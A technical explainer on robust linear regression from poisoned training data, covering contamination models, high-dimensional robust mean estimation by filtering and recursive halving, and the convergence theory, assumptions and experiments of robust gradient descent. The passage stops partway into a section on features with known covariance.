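# Robust linear regression from poisoned data by robust gradient estimation, and what it must assume about features and noise

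## How poisoned rows break least squares, and how a mean can be estimated in spite of them

Linear regression predicts a number, the label, as a linear function of measured quantities, the features. The usual method, least squares, picks the coefficients that minimize the sum of squared prediction errors on the training data. A few bad rows in that data can move the coefficients anywhere. Robust regression looks for fits that such rows cannot move far. The bad rows may be mistakes or natural outliers, which are common in biological datasets. They may also come from data poisoning, in which someone plants or alters training examples to spoil the model that others will fit to them.

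One family of remedies keeps gradient descent, a standard fitting procedure, but replaces the step that averages the gradient vectors over all rows. The robust version estimates the mean of those vectors by a method that tolerates corrupted points. Most of what follows explains how to estimate a mean when some points are corrupted, because the regression method's strength and limits both come from that step.

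### The linear model and its gradient

A row of training data consists of a vector x of d features and a label y. Clean rows follow the linear model y = ⟨x, θ*⟩ + w, where θ* is the true parameter, a vector of d coefficients, and the inner product ⟨x, θ*⟩ is the sum of each feature times its coefficient. The noise w is independent of x and has mean zero and variance σ². The features have mean zero and covariance matrix Σ, so their variance along a unit vector v is vᵀΣv.

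For a candidate parameter θ, the squared loss on one row is ½(y − ⟨x, θ⟩)². Its gradient with respect to θ is (⟨x, θ⟩ − y)x, the prediction error on that row times the row's features. Gradient descent repeatedly averages these vectors over the n rows and moves θ a small step in the direction opposite the average. It converges to the least-squares fit, where the average gradient is zero.

Substituting the model for y turns the gradient of a clean row into ⟨x, θ − θ*⟩x − wx. The noise term wx has mean zero, so the expected gradient under the clean distribution, called the population gradient, is Σ(θ − θ*). If the features vary in every direction, this is zero only at θ*, so gradient descent would end at θ* if it could follow the population gradient. *Robust Estimation via Robust Gradient Estimation* (Prasad, Suggala and colleagues, 2018) sets the problem up this way, with a population loss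 of ½(θ − θ*)ᵀΣ(θ − θ*) plus a constant from the noise.

### What the adversary may do

Strong contamination starts with a random draw of n clean rows. An adversary inspects all of them, chooses any ε fraction, and replaces the features and labels in those rows with arbitrary values. The algorithm receives the resulting n rows with no indication of which ones were replaced. *On efficient robust regression with subquadratic samples* (Adil, Błasiok and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition for regression.

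In Peter Huber's milder model of 1964, each row comes from the clean distribution with probability 1 − ε, and otherwise from a distribution that the adversary chose without seeing the sample. This adversary can only add bad rows, whereas a strong adversary can also delete good ones, such as the few extreme rows that carry most of the information about some direction.

*On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (2021) proves that Huber's model is equivalent to its adaptive version, in which the adversary reads the sample before adding points. Security researchers call the adaptive version "data poisoning". *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (2024) extends the result to other kinds of corruption, including replacement, provided the algorithm may draw a polynomially larger sample. Neither result makes Huber contamination equivalent to strong contamination,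 because a strong adversary can also delete points. Researchers are still studying how such differences affect an adversary's power (Kamath, *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics*, 2024).

Some work on "robust regression" assumes a much weaker adversary. *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response* (2026) compares models in which the adversary can alter labels but not feature vectors. Such guarantees don't cover an attacker who writes whole rows.

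The algorithms also differ in what information they require, and most take ε as an input. Kamath notes that not knowing ε usually matters little, though there are exceptions. When ε and the covariance are both unknown, the data may not determine the answer.

### Five rows out of a hundred

In an example with one feature and no noise, 95 rows have x equal to 1 or −1 and y = 2x, so the true slope is 2. The adversary supplies the other five rows, each with x = 10 and y = −20.

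For a line through the origin, the least-squares slope is the sum of xy divided by the sum of x². The clean rows add 190 to the numerator and 95 to the denominator, while the corrupted rows add −1,000 and 500, so the fitted slope is −810/595, or about −1.36. Equivalently, least squares averages the slopes y/x of the individual rows with weights x². Each corrupted row has slope −2 and a hundred times the weight of a clean row. The fit misses every clean label by about 3.36, whereas always guessing zero would miss by 2.

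Gradient descent goes wrong at its first step. At θ = 0 each clean row has gradient −2, so a step on clean data alone would correctly raise the slope. Each corrupted row has gradient 200, which brings the average over all hundred rows to (−190 + 1,000)/100 = 8.1, so the step lowers the slope instead.

The adversary could push the slope to any value with one row instead of five, by giving it an ordinary feature, x = 1, and an extreme enough label. In this example the median is an easy fix, since the median of the hundred gradients at θ = 0 is −2, exactly the clean value. More generally, for a one-dimensional Gaussian with variance 1, the median of a corrupted sample differs from the true mean by an amount of order ε, plus the usual sampling error, and no estimator can improve on that order.

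### Why checking rows one at a time fails

The difficulty arises when the points have many coordinates. Suppose d = 500 and the clean points are Gaussian with mean zero and variance 1 in each coordinate. The squared length of a point is a sum of 500 terms that average 1, so a typical clean point has length √500, or about 22. The clean points therefore lie in a thin shell far from their mean.

Now suppose 5% of the points are corrupted and all lie at the same place, at distance 20 from the true mean. A test that discards points too far from the centre keeps them, because they are closer to it than most clean points are. They still move the mean by 0.05 × 20 = 1. The clean points' distances from the mean vary by only about 0.7, so an analyst might also discard points that are suspiciously close, but the adversary would then move the cluster out to 22 and shift the mean by 1.1. *Recent Advances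 in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) shows more generally that corrupted points at distance √d in a common direction survive any such pruning and move the mean by about ε√d. With d = 50,000 and the same 5%, the shift would be about 11.

Taking the median of each coordinate separately leaves an error of order ε in every coordinate, and these d errors can add up to a vector of length ε√d. The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the sample, can be off by as much. John Tukey's median, which dates from 1975, avoids the factor √d. It is the point that lies deepest in the data from every direction at once, and its error on Gaussian data is of order ε in any dimension. But computing it is NP-hard, and the exact methods take time exponential in d. According to Kamath, every method before 2016 either needed exponential time or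 had an error that grew with a power of the dimension. Huber complained in 1997 that the proposals of the time could not handle a regression of even 2,000 rows and 50 columns.

In 2016, Diakonikolas, Kamath, Kane, Li, Moitra and Stewart found a polynomial-time estimator whose error does not grow with d, and Lai, Rao and Vempala found one whose error grows only with √(log d). Neither method tries to identify every corrupted point, which is impossible. If the adversary scatters corrupted points over the shell in random directions, they look exactly like clean ones, but their effects on the mean mostly cancel. Corrupted points do harm only when they pull the mean in a similar direction, and that alignment can be detected.

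### The trace in the variance

In the earlier example, 5% of the points form a cluster at distance 20. In the direction of that cluster, the clean points have variance 1, but the whole sample has variance 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 20² − 1² = 19.95. The cluster multiplies the variance in that direction by about twenty, even though no test of individual points would detect it.

A small group of points can move the mean far only if those points lie far away, which must inflate the variance because it grows with the square of distance. Suppose an ε share of the points moves the mean by δ along a unit vector v. The shift equals ε times the average displacement of those points along v, so their average displacement must be δ/ε. The average of a square is at least the square of the average, so their mean squared displacement is at least (δ/ε)². Since they make up an ε share of the sample, they contribute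 at least ε(δ/ε)² = δ²/ε to the spread along v. With δ = 1 and ε = 0.05 this gives 20, which differs from the exact figure because of a small correction for the shifted centre.

Conversely, if no direction shows excess variance, no group of corrupted points can have moved the mean by much. A computer can check all directions at once by computing the top eigenvalue of the sample covariance matrix, which is the largest variance along any direction. The corresponding eigenvector gives the direction of that variance.

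The full statement must also account for the clean rows that the adversary deleted. A clean sample is stable with tolerance τ if, no matter which ε share of it is removed, its mean stays within τ of the true mean and its variance in every direction stays within τ²/ε of 1. If an adversary corrupts an ε share of such a sample, and the top eigenvalue of the corrupted sample's covariance is 1 + λ, then the sample mean is within a constant multiple of τ + √(ελ) of the true mean. The textbook chapter *Efficient High-Dimensional Robust Mean Estimation* proves this by splitting the variance along the line that joins the mean of the surviving clean points to the mean of the corrupted ones. That variance includes the squared gap between the two means, multiplied by ε(1 − ε), so a bound on the total variance also bounds the gap.

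### The filter

An algorithm known as the filter turns this certificate into a procedure. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2017), in *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical*, give a version that assumes only an upper bound on the clean variance. After rescaling so that this bound is 1, it runs as follows:

1. Compute the mean and the covariance matrix of the current points.
2. Find the top eigenvalue and its eigenvector v.
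3. If the eigenvalue is at most 9, return the mean and stop.
4. Otherwise, measure how far each point lies from the mean along v, and let a be the largest of these distances.
5. Draw a random number Z between 0 and 1 with density 2z, which favours high values. Remove every point whose distance along v is at least Za, and go back to the start.

The random threshold removes a point at distance r if Z ≤ r/a, which happens with probability (r/a)². Each point's probability of removal is therefore proportional to its contribution to the variance along v. When the variance is far too high and ε is small, corrupted points must account for most of it, so on average each pass removes at least three corrupted points for every clean one. The filter does discard some clean data, but the proof shows that, with good probability, the total loss stays within a constant multiple of ε. The procedure must end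 because each pass removes at least the farthest point.

In the example with d = 500, suppose 500 of 10,000 points are corrupted. Along v, the sample mean is at 1 and the corrupted cluster is at 20, so a = 19 and the first pass removes the whole cluster whatever the value of Z. The clean points have a mean squared distance of 2 from the sample mean along v, so the first pass also removes, on average, a share 2/19² of them, or about 53 out of 9,500. The top eigenvalue then drops to roughly 1.5, which sampling noise alone produces with this many points and dimensions, and the filter returns a mean close to the true one.

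Diakonikolas and colleagues tested a filter on Gaussian data with a tenth of the points corrupted and d between 100 and 400. They designed the corrupted points so that none stood out individually. The errors of pruning, the geometric median and RANSAC (a method that works from random subsamples) all grew with d. After tuning, the filter's error was almost the same as that of averaging only the clean points. With the thresholds from the theory, a naive implementation removed no outliers in many realistic cases, so the researchers adjusted the cut-off until the filter discarded roughly an ε share of the data.

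Robust gradient descent calls a mean estimator at every step, so the estimator's running time matters too. A filter may need many passes, each requiring an eigenvector computation. *High-Dimensional Robust Mean Estimation in Nearly-Linear Time* (Cheng, Diakonikolas and Ge, 2018) replaces the filter with an optimisation method that reaches the same accuracy in time nearly proportional to the size of the data, for fixed ε. Another method assigns a weight to each point and directly minimises the top eigenvalue of the weighted covariance. *High-Dimensional Robust Mean Estimation via Gradient Descent* (Cheng, Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2020) proves that gradient descent on the weights works even though the problem is not convex.

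### Why the error is of order √ε

Suppose the analyst knows only that the clean points have variance at most s² in every direction. The true variance along some direction v may be far below s², and then corrupted points can add variance of order s² along v without being detected. Corrupted points that shift the mean by δ along v add about δ²/ε to the variance, so they can escape detection as long as δ is at most of order s√ε. Deleting an ε share of the clean points can shift the mean by a similar amount.

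Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that the filter achieves this order. With about (d log d)/ε points, it returns, with probability at least 9/10, an estimate within a constant times s√ε of the true mean. The dimension affects how many points the method needs but not the final error. More data does not help beyond this, unlike in ordinary statistics, where the error goes to zero as the sample grows.

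No algorithm can do better under the same assumption, as a small example shows. Suppose one distribution always gives 0, and another gives 0 with probability 1 − ε and s/√ε with probability ε. The second has mean s√ε and variance below s². An adversary who replaces the second distribution's large values with zeros makes the two samples identical, so any estimator must be wrong by at least s√ε/2 for one of the two distributions. For ε = 0.05 and s = 1, the large value is about 4.5 and the unavoidable error is about 0.11.

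With clean variance 1 and 5% corruption, a stopping threshold of 9 could leave in place a single cluster that shifts the mean by about 0.65. In 500 dimensions, that is only moderately better than the shift of 1.1 that can get past a length test. The guarantee is useful mainly because its error bound does not grow with d. An analyst who knows the clean covariance exactly, and knows that the tails are light, can set the threshold much closer to 1 and reduce the error to nearly ε.

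### Conditioning, and two ways to measure error

In regression, the covariance Σ of the features also determines how easily an error in θ can be detected. The condition number κ is the largest eigenvalue of Σ divided by the smallest. It equals 1 when the features vary equally in all directions, and it is large when some combination of features hardly varies.

The error of an estimate θ can be measured in two ways. The parameter error is the Euclidean length of θ − θ*. The prediction error is the square root of (θ − θ*)ᵀΣ(θ − θ*), the typical size of the difference between the predictions of θ and θ* on clean data. If two uncorrelated features have variances 1 and 0.01, so that κ = 100, and θ is wrong by 1 in only the second feature's coefficient, the parameter error is 1. The prediction error is only 0.1, because the second feature is usually small. When the largest eigenvalue of Σ is 1,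 the parameter error can be up to √κ times the prediction error. Guarantees on the two errors therefore differ in strength, and published bounds use both.

The population gradient Σ(θ − θ*) shrinks the same mistake further. In the example, its second coordinate is 0.01, so an error of that size in the estimated gradient can hide a coefficient that is wrong by 1. Ill-conditioned features are therefore hard for robust gradient methods.

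If Σ were known, whitening would remove the difficulty by replacing each x with Σ^(−1/2)x and each θ with Σ^(1/2)θ. This leaves all predictions unchanged, gives the features variance 1 in every direction, and makes parameter error in the new coordinates equal to prediction error in the old ones. But Σ is usually unknown, and the adversary has corrupted the features needed to estimate it.

### The gradient is a mean

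For a fixed parameter θ, each of the n rows gives a gradient (⟨x, θ⟩ − y)x, which is a point in d dimensions. The points from clean rows have the population gradient as their expected value, and an adversary who controls an ε share of the rows controls at most an ε share of the points. Estimating the population gradient is therefore a robust mean estimation problem. Prasad and colleagues built their method on this observation.

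Gradients are also a better guide than features to which rows are harmful. A row with huge features that lies exactly on the true line is harmless, and its gradient at θ* is zero. Checking features alone would miss a row with ordinary features and an absurd label, but that row has a huge gradient.

The estimator needs a bound on the variance of the clean gradients, the s² of the earlier argument. Diakonikolas and Kane calculate that this variance along a unit vector v is at most σ² times the mean of ⟨v, x⟩², plus the mean of ⟨v, x⟩²⟨x, θ − θ*⟩². The last term involves fourth powers of the features, so the method must assume something about their fourth moments as well as their variance. That term shrinks as θ approaches θ*, so the gradient estimates become more accurate as the descent goes on.

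In the example with a hundred rows, every clean gradient equals θ − 2. At θ = 0, the clean gradients are −2 and the five corrupted ones are 200. An estimator that discards the corrupted gradients returns −2, so the first step raises the slope towards 2.

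## Robust gradient descent: a robust mean at every step

Even a good robust estimator returns a slightly wrong gradient, and gradient descent uses many of these in a row. Prasad and colleagues worked out how much error the descent can tolerate, in a 2018 preprint that the Journal of the Royal Statistical Society published in 2020. Holland and Ikeda (2017) had already replaced the average gradient for heavy-tailed data in *Efficient learning with robust gradient descent*, and they credit Chen and colleagues with a near-simultaneous method for networks of computers, some of which may return nonsense. Prasad and colleagues added a general convergence theorem and applied it to Huber contamination.

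### The algorithm

The user chooses a starting parameter, a step size h and a number of steps T. The algorithm then runs as follows:

1. Divide the n rows into T batches of equal size.
2. Take an unused batch and compute the gradient (⟨x, θ⟩ − y)x of every row in it at the current θ.
3. Estimate the mean of these gradients robustly, and call the result g.
4. Move from θ to θ − hg. If the user has restricted θ to some convex set, such as a ball, and the new point lies outside it, replace it with the nearest point of the set. This is the projection step.
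5. Return to step 2 until no batches remain.

The algorithm uses a fresh batch of rows at each step because the proof requires it. A guarantee for robust mean estimation applies to independent draws from a fixed distribution, so it covers the gradients at a θ chosen without looking at the rows. After one step, θ depends on the rows used to compute it. If the algorithm reused those rows, their gradients at the new θ would no longer be independent draws, and the guarantee would not apply. A new batch avoids this because θ was computed without its rows. However, each step then uses only n/T rows, so 100,000 rows and 18 steps leave about 5,600 rows per step. Prasad and colleagues regard the splitting as a theoretical convenience that a more complex argument could probably remove, and they report that their experiments support this view.

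### A robust mean by repeated halving

Step 3 can use any robust mean estimator. Prasad and colleagues use the one from *Agnostic Estimation of Mean and Covariance* (Lai, Rao and Vempala, 2016). Like the filter, it looks for corruption in the covariance matrix, but it uses the eigenvectors to divide up the space rather than to remove points.

In one dimension, the estimator finds the shortest interval that contains roughly a 1 − 2ε share of the points and averages the points inside it. In d dimensions it works recursively:

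1. Apply the one-dimensional estimator to each coordinate to get a rough centre. Keep only the points in the smallest ball around this centre that holds roughly a 1 − 2ε share of them.
2. Compute the covariance matrix of the remaining points. Split the space into the d/2 principal directions with the largest variance and the d/2 with the smallest.
3. In the low-variance half, take the ordinary average.
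4. In the high-variance half, start again from step 1 with d/2 dimensions, and continue until only one is left.

An adversary can hide the shift of the mean from a search along only the direction of largest variance. In an example from Lai and colleagues, a tenth of the corrupted points lie far out along one axis, evenly on both sides of the mean, so they inflate the variance along that axis without moving the mean. The other corrupted points sit together at a smaller distance along a perpendicular axis and shift the mean in that direction.

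The adversary cannot shift the mean far in most directions at once. Suppose the clean points are Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction. After trimming, every remaining corrupted point lies within a distance of order √d from the mean, so its squared distance is at most of order d. An ε share of such points adds at most order εd to the total variance over all d directions. At most half of the directions can therefore have excess variance much above 2ε, up to a constant factor. The variance in the low-variance half is thus close to 1, so corrupted points cannot have shifted the mean far in those directions.

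Reducing 500 dimensions to one takes about nine rounds of halving. Each round leaves a squared error of order ε in its own set of directions. These sets are perpendicular, so the squared errors add up to order ε log d, and the final error carries a factor √(log d). For points whose variance is at most s² in every direction and whose fourth moments are also bounded, the error is of order s√(ε log d) once the sample is large enough. Lai and colleagues' Matlab code handled 5,000 points in 500 dimensions within a couple of seconds on a laptop.

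### How much gradient error the descent can tolerate

Prasad and colleagues separate the descent from the estimator by means of one inequality. An estimator satisfies it with constants α and β if, at any fixed θ, its output g obeys, with high probability,

‖g − Σ(θ − θ*)‖ ≤ α‖θ − θ*‖ + β.

This is the oracle condition. The vector Σ(θ − θ*) is the population gradient, so the left side is the error of the gradient estimate. The α part of the allowed error shrinks as θ approaches the true parameter θ*, but the β part remains.

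Let m and M be the smallest and largest eigenvalues of Σ, so that κ = M/m, and let the step size be h = 2/(m + M). By the theorem, if α < m, the distance r = ‖θ − θ*‖ shrinks geometrically until it reaches a floor proportional to β.

For squared loss the proof takes a few lines. Write g = Σ(θ − θ*) + e, where e is the estimation error. Before any projection, the new parameter θ′ = θ − hg satisfies

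θ′ − θ* = (I − hΣ)(θ − θ*) − he.

The eigenvalues of I − hΣ lie between 1 − hM and 1 − hm. With the chosen step size these two numbers are −(M − m)/(M + m) and +(M − m)/(M + m), so the first term on the right has length at most r(M − m)/(M + m). The oracle condition limits the second term to h(αr + β). Adding them gives

r′ ≤ ρr + hβ, with ρ = (M − m + 2α)/(M + m).

The projection cannot spoil this, because moving to the nearest point of a convex set that contains θ* never increases the distance to θ*. The contraction factor ρ is below 1 exactly when α < m. Applying the inequality t times, from an initial distance r₀, gives

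r ≤ ρᵗr₀ + hβ(1 + ρ + ρ² + …) ≤ ρᵗr₀ + hβ/(1 − ρ),

and the last term simplifies to β/(m − α).

Prasad and colleagues prove the result for any smooth and strongly convex population loss, using a standard inequality from convex optimisation instead of the eigenvalue argument. The proof is now a routine tool, and *Convex Basins in Single-Index Model Loss Landscapes* (2026) uses the same form of step size and the same induction.

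Suppose Σ has smallest eigenvalue 1 and largest eigenvalue 4. The step size h is then 2/5 = 0.4, and the contraction factor is 0.6 + 0.4α. With exact gradients, the distance to θ* would fall by 40% per step. With α = 0.5 the factor is 0.8, so the distance falls by 20% per step until it nears the floor. The published theorem puts the floor at β/(1 − ρ), which is 5β here. Its proof keeps the factor h and gives 0.4β/0.2 = 2β, which equals β/(m − α). The published form is valid but loose when h is at most 1. If the features are scaled so small that h exceeds 1, only the form with h is correct. If the starting point is 100β away from θ*, 18 steps bring the first term below 2β. Further steps gain little, and in the theorem they weaken the guarantee because more steps mean smaller batches.

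The condition α < m is needed because ill-conditioned features produce only a weak gradient in some directions. If θ is wrong by r in the direction where the features vary least, the population gradient has length only mr, and an estimation error of αr with α ≥ m can cancel it completely.

Poor conditioning also slows the descent. With κ = 100, the contraction factor is 99/101, or about 0.98, even with exact gradients. Momentum is a common remedy, and Marchis and Loh (2025) analysed robust gradient descent with Nesterov momentum in *On the Benefits of Accelerated Optimization in Robust and Private Estimation*. Under Huber contamination, their guarantee gives a final error of the same order as without momentum. It holds only for κ below about 1.77, so it doesn't cover the badly conditioned problems that most need acceleration.

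### Where the limit on ε comes from

Applying the theorem to regression requires finding α and β, which both depend on how widely the clean gradients scatter. The bound from Diakonikolas and Kane given earlier shows that the variance of these gradients along a unit vector v is at most σ² times the mean of ⟨v, x⟩², plus the mean of ⟨v, x⟩²⟨x, θ − θ*⟩².

The first term is at most σ²M. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the second is at most the square root of the product of the fourth moments of ⟨v, x⟩ and ⟨x, θ − θ*⟩.

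Bounded fourth moments now enter as an assumption: in every direction, the fourth moment of the features is at most a constant C times the square of their second moment. For a Gaussian, C = 3. Under this assumption the product of the two square roots is at most C times M times Mr². Altogether, the variance of the clean gradients in any direction is at most

σ²M + CM²r².

Prasad and colleagues derive the same bound with a slightly larger constant. For standard Gaussian features, where Σ is the identity, the largest variance is exactly σ² + 2r².

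The robust mean estimator's error is of order √(ε log d) times the square root of this variance. Since √(a + b) is at most √a + √b, the error splits into the two terms of the oracle condition. Up to constants, and with enough data,

α = M√(ε log d) and β = σ√M·√(ε log d).

The theorem requires α < m. Squaring M√(ε log d) < m and rearranging shows that ε must be below a constant times m²/(M² log d), or 1/(κ² log d). The factor 1/κ arises because the scatter of the gradients depends on the largest eigenvalue, while the signal may be as weak as the smallest. It is squared because the error of a robust mean grows with √ε, so halving the error requires cutting the corruption to a quarter. If the method could tolerate 10% corruption at κ = 1, this scaling would allow only 0.1% at κ = 10 and 0.001% at κ = 100.

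The log d in the limit comes entirely from the halving estimator. *Optimal Robust Linear Regression in Nearly Linear Time* (Cherapanamjeri, Aras and colleagues, 2020) removes it with a faster estimator but still requires ε to be below a constant divided by κ². Later methods relax this limit to 1/κ.

If ε is small enough that α is at most m/2, the floor β/(m − α) is at most 2β/m. For well-conditioned features of unit scale, the final parameter error is therefore of order σ√(ε log d), regardless of the size of θ* or how far from it the descent started. In general, with the largest eigenvalue scaled to 1, the error is of order σκ√(ε log d).

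This is not the best possible error for every kind of data. When features and noise are Gaussian, the known lower bound is of order ε, which is ten times smaller than √ε at ε = 0.01. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure is not optimal in this sense. *Generalized Resilience and Robust Statistics* (2019) also derives robust regression from the general approach of robust gradient estimation, but "not necessarily optimally".

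Enough corruption defeats any gradient estimator. With standard Gaussian features and noise of variance 1, Prasad and colleagues argue that every robust mean estimator can be wrong by order ε√(1 + 2r²), where r is the distance to θ* and also the length of the population gradient. If r is smaller than that error, an adversary can make the true gradient indistinguishable from zero and so keep the descent at its starting point. For a start at distance r₀, this happens when ε exceeds a constant times r₀/√(1 + 2r₀²). When r₀ is large, the ratio is close to 1/√2, so only a large corrupted share can stop the descent. Close to θ*, the ratio is about r₀, and the limit only restates that errors smaller than order ε are impossible.

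### What the theorem assumes and what the user supplies

The regression theorem covers Huber contamination and requires features with bounded eighth moments and noise with bounded fourth moments. These conditions are stronger than the fourth-moment condition in the variance calculation because the halving estimator requires the gradients to have bounded fourth moments. A gradient contains products of two features and is linear in the noise, so its fourth moment involves eighth powers of the features and fourth powers of the noise.

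Marchis and Loh found a gap at this point. The bounded fourth moment condition requires the fourth moment of the gradients to be at most a constant times the square of their variance. Prasad and colleagues bound both the fourth moment and the variance from above, but proving the condition requires a lower bound on the variance. Marchis and Loh repair the argument for linear regression by adding conditions on the features' moments and requiring the noise variance to stay above a positive constant. With standard Gaussian features, the variance of the gradients is at least σ² + r² in every direction, so the condition holds.

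The gap concerns the choice of estimator and does not affect the convergence theorem. A filter that needs only a bound on the variance would avoid both the extra moment assumptions and the factor √(log d). But the user would have to supply that bound, which changes from step to step because the variance of the gradients depends on r.

The sample must also be large. The error bound for the halving estimator contains √ε and two terms that vanish as the batch grows. Ignoring logarithms, these two terms are (d/n)^(3/8) and (εd²/n)^(1/4), where n is here the number of rows in the batch. The second falls below √ε only when n exceeds about d²/ε, which is 100,000 rows per batch for d = 100 and ε = 0.1. Lai and colleagues state their guarantee for a sample nearly proportional to d, but the finite-sample analysis by Prasad and colleagues produces the d² term, and Cherapanamjeri and colleagues also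 say the method needs a number of rows quadratic in the dimension.

The user has to supply several quantities:

- **The corrupted share ε**, which determines how many points the estimator trims.
- **Bounds on the eigenvalues m and M**, which set the step size.
- **The number of steps T**, which ideally depends on the distance from the start to θ* and on the noise level.
- **A failure probability δ**, which the algorithm divides among the T steps.

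The eigenvalue bounds can be hard to obtain, since they describe the clean features and the adversary may have changed the features in the data. Overestimating the largest eigenvalue M is safer than underestimating it, because an overestimate only slows the descent, while an underestimate can make it diverge. Suppose the true eigenvalues are 1 and 4 but the user believes that both are 1. The step size is then 1 instead of 0.4, the factor 1 − hM is −3, and even with exact gradients the error in the direction with eigenvalue 4 triples at every step. If the user instead believes that the largest eigenvalue is 40, the step size is about 0.05 and the contraction factor with exact gradients is 0.95 instead of 0.6. The floor β/(m − α) stays the same, because a shorter step reduces the progress and the error added by the inexact gradient in equal proportion.

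### Why one robust estimate is not enough

Linear regression has a closed-form solution, which suggests a method without iteration. The true parameter equals the inverse of Σ times the mean of xy, so the plug-in estimator estimates both quantities robustly and multiplies them. In the most favourable case, Σ is known to be the identity and only the mean of xy must be estimated.

The plug-in error grows with ‖θ*‖ because the vectors xy scatter more widely when θ* is large. With Gaussian features and noise of variance 1, their largest variance in any direction is 1 + 2‖θ*‖², so the error is of order √((1 + 2‖θ*‖²) ε log d). Prasad and colleagues cite a lower bound showing that no robust estimator of the mean of xy can avoid the dependence on ‖θ*‖. If each of 100 coefficients equals 1, then ‖θ*‖ = 10 and the largest standard deviation is about 14 times what the noise alone would cause.

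The plug-in estimator is the first step of robust gradient descent when it starts at θ = 0. There, the gradient of a row is −xy, and with Σ equal to the identity the step size is 1, so the first step gives the robust estimate of the mean of xy. At each later step, the scatter of the gradients depends on the remaining error instead of on ‖θ*‖.

Suppose the robust estimator's error is always 0.2 times the square root of the largest variance, √(1 + 2r²). Starting from r = 10, the first step leaves an error of 2.84, which is the plug-in estimator's final error. The next four steps reduce it to 0.83, 0.31, 0.22 and 0.21. After that, the noise accounts for nearly all of the error, and more steps do not help.

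### Experiments on regression

The main synthetic test used standard Gaussian features, true coefficients all equal to 1, and noise of variance 0.1. A tenth of the rows were corrupted. Their features came from a Gaussian with standard deviation d in each coordinate, and their labels were all 0. The test used 10d/ε² rows, or 1,000 per feature, to make sampling error negligible.

At d = 100 these outliers have 10,000 times the squared feature size of the clean rows, and θ = 0 fits them all exactly. Least squares therefore returns an estimate near zero, with error close to ‖θ*‖ = 10.

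Prasad and colleagues compared their robust gradient descent with least squares, the plug-in estimator, RANSAC, regression with Huber's loss (which limits the influence of large prediction errors), and TORRENT, which alternates between fitting a model and keeping the rows that fit it best. The errors of all five grew with the dimension, while the error of robust gradient descent stayed near 0.1. Its error rose in proportion to ε, which is better than the √ε rate in the theorem. Larger ε also slowed convergence, and beyond some point the algorithm stayed at its starting value, as expected from the lower-bound argument.

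The test shows that robust gradient descent works under a kind of corruption that makes several popular methods fail. It is weaker evidence about a clever adversary, because the outliers are easy to detect. A clean feature vector in this test has length about √d and a corrupted one about d√d, or 10 and 1,000 at d = 100. Discarding rows with unusually long feature vectors would have removed the outliers before any fitting. The easy corruption may also explain why the error grows linearly with ε in this test, since the theorem has to allow for the worst case.

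In a second experiment, the researchers reconstructed photographs of faces from the Cropped Yale dataset, which covers 38 people. They computed 20 "eigenfaces", basic patterns whose weighted sums approximate a face, from eight mildly lit images per person. They then covered parts of one test image per person with ten randomly placed blocks of 30 × 30 pixels, repeating this ten times per image. Finding the weights is a regression problem. Each of the 192 × 168 pixels is a row, the 20 eigenface values at that pixel are its features, and its brightness is the label. The blocks corrupt up to 28% of the rows.

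| Method | Mean root mean square error |
|---|---|
| Best possible with these eigenfaces | 0.05 |
| Robust gradient descent | 0.09 |
| Self-scaled regularized robust regression | 0.13 |
| TORRENT | 0.175 |
| Least squares | 0.21 |

Robust gradient descent removed three quarters of the avoidable error of least squares, and the next-best method removed half. The result is encouraging because real faces don't follow the linear model exactly. But the blocks alter only the labels. The features are eigenfaces, which are uncorrupted and the same for every image, so the experiment does not test corrupted features, which the method was designed to handle. There were also images that none of the methods could reconstruct.

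### Choosing ε by a tournament

In practice the user rarely knows ε. The standard method of trying several values and keeping the one with the lowest average loss on held-out data can fail here, because the held-out data are corrupted too and a few extreme rows can dominate the average. Replacing the average with a robust mean is circular, because the robust mean also needs ε.

Prasad and colleagues instead adapt a tournament from the theory of density estimation. They run the algorithm with several values of ε and treat each resulting parameter as a complete probability model of the data. For each pair of models, they consider the set A of possible data points to which the first model gives a higher density than the second. The model whose probability for A is closer to the share of held-out data in A wins the match, and the model with the fewest losses wins the tournament.

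This comparison is robust because each row counts only once towards the share of rows in A, however extreme it is, whereas a single extreme row can change an average without limit. Suppose one model predicts a share of 0.5 and the other, which is correct, predicts 0.7. With 5% of the rows corrupted, the observed share in a large sample must lie between 0.665 and 0.715, so the correct model wins wherever the adversary puts the bad rows.

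The method requires a model of the whole distribution, which least squares does not. It also guarantees closeness between distributions, which implies a small parameter error only for models where close distributions have close parameters. In the synthetic regression test, the tournament's choice performed about as well as the algorithm given the true ε, and its error did not grow with the dimension.

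### Heavy tails without an adversary

The convergence theorem applies to any estimator that meets the oracle condition, so the same descent can handle uncorrupted data with occasional extreme values. For this case, Prasad and colleagues use a median of means. They divide the batch into blocks, average the gradients within each block, and take the geometric median of the block averages. The number of blocks depends only on the desired failure probability, and is 17 for a 1% probability of failure at a single step.

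This variant needs only bounded fourth moments for the features and finite variance for the noise. For well-conditioned features, its error is of order σ√(d/n) up to logarithmic factors, where n is again the batch size, so the error goes to zero as the data grow. In simulations with 128 features and heavy-tailed Pareto noise, it had a lower error than least squares and the other methods tested, even with 12 times as many rows as features.

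It offers little protection against poisoning. With 17 blocks, an adversary can control most of the averages, and therefore the median, by placing one extreme row in each of nine blocks, however many rows the batch contains. Holland and Ikeda also criticise the method because small samples allow too few blocks for good robustness, and computing a geometric median at every step adds considerable overhead. Their algorithm uses all the rows together and reduces the influence of extreme values in each coordinate of the gradient separately.

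## Features with known covariance: error nearly proportional to the corrupted share

Robust gradient descent has error of order √ε because the analyst has only a rough upper bound on how widely the clean gradients scatter. If the features are Gaussian with a known covariance, the analyst can calculate that scatter and detect much smaller departures from it. *Efficient Algorithms and Lower Bounds for Robust Linear Regression* (Diakonikolas, Kong and Stewart, 2018) uses this to reduce the error to order σε log(1/ε). It assumes that Σ is the identity, the noise is also Gaussian, and ε is below some small constant, and it allows strong contamination. Whitening reduces any other known covariance to this case.

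### A robust mean of yx

The starting point is the plug-in estimate described earlier, a robust mean of the vectors yx. Gaussian features add an exact formula for the covariance matrix of the clean vectors:

(σ² + ‖θ*‖²)I + θ*θ*ᵀ.

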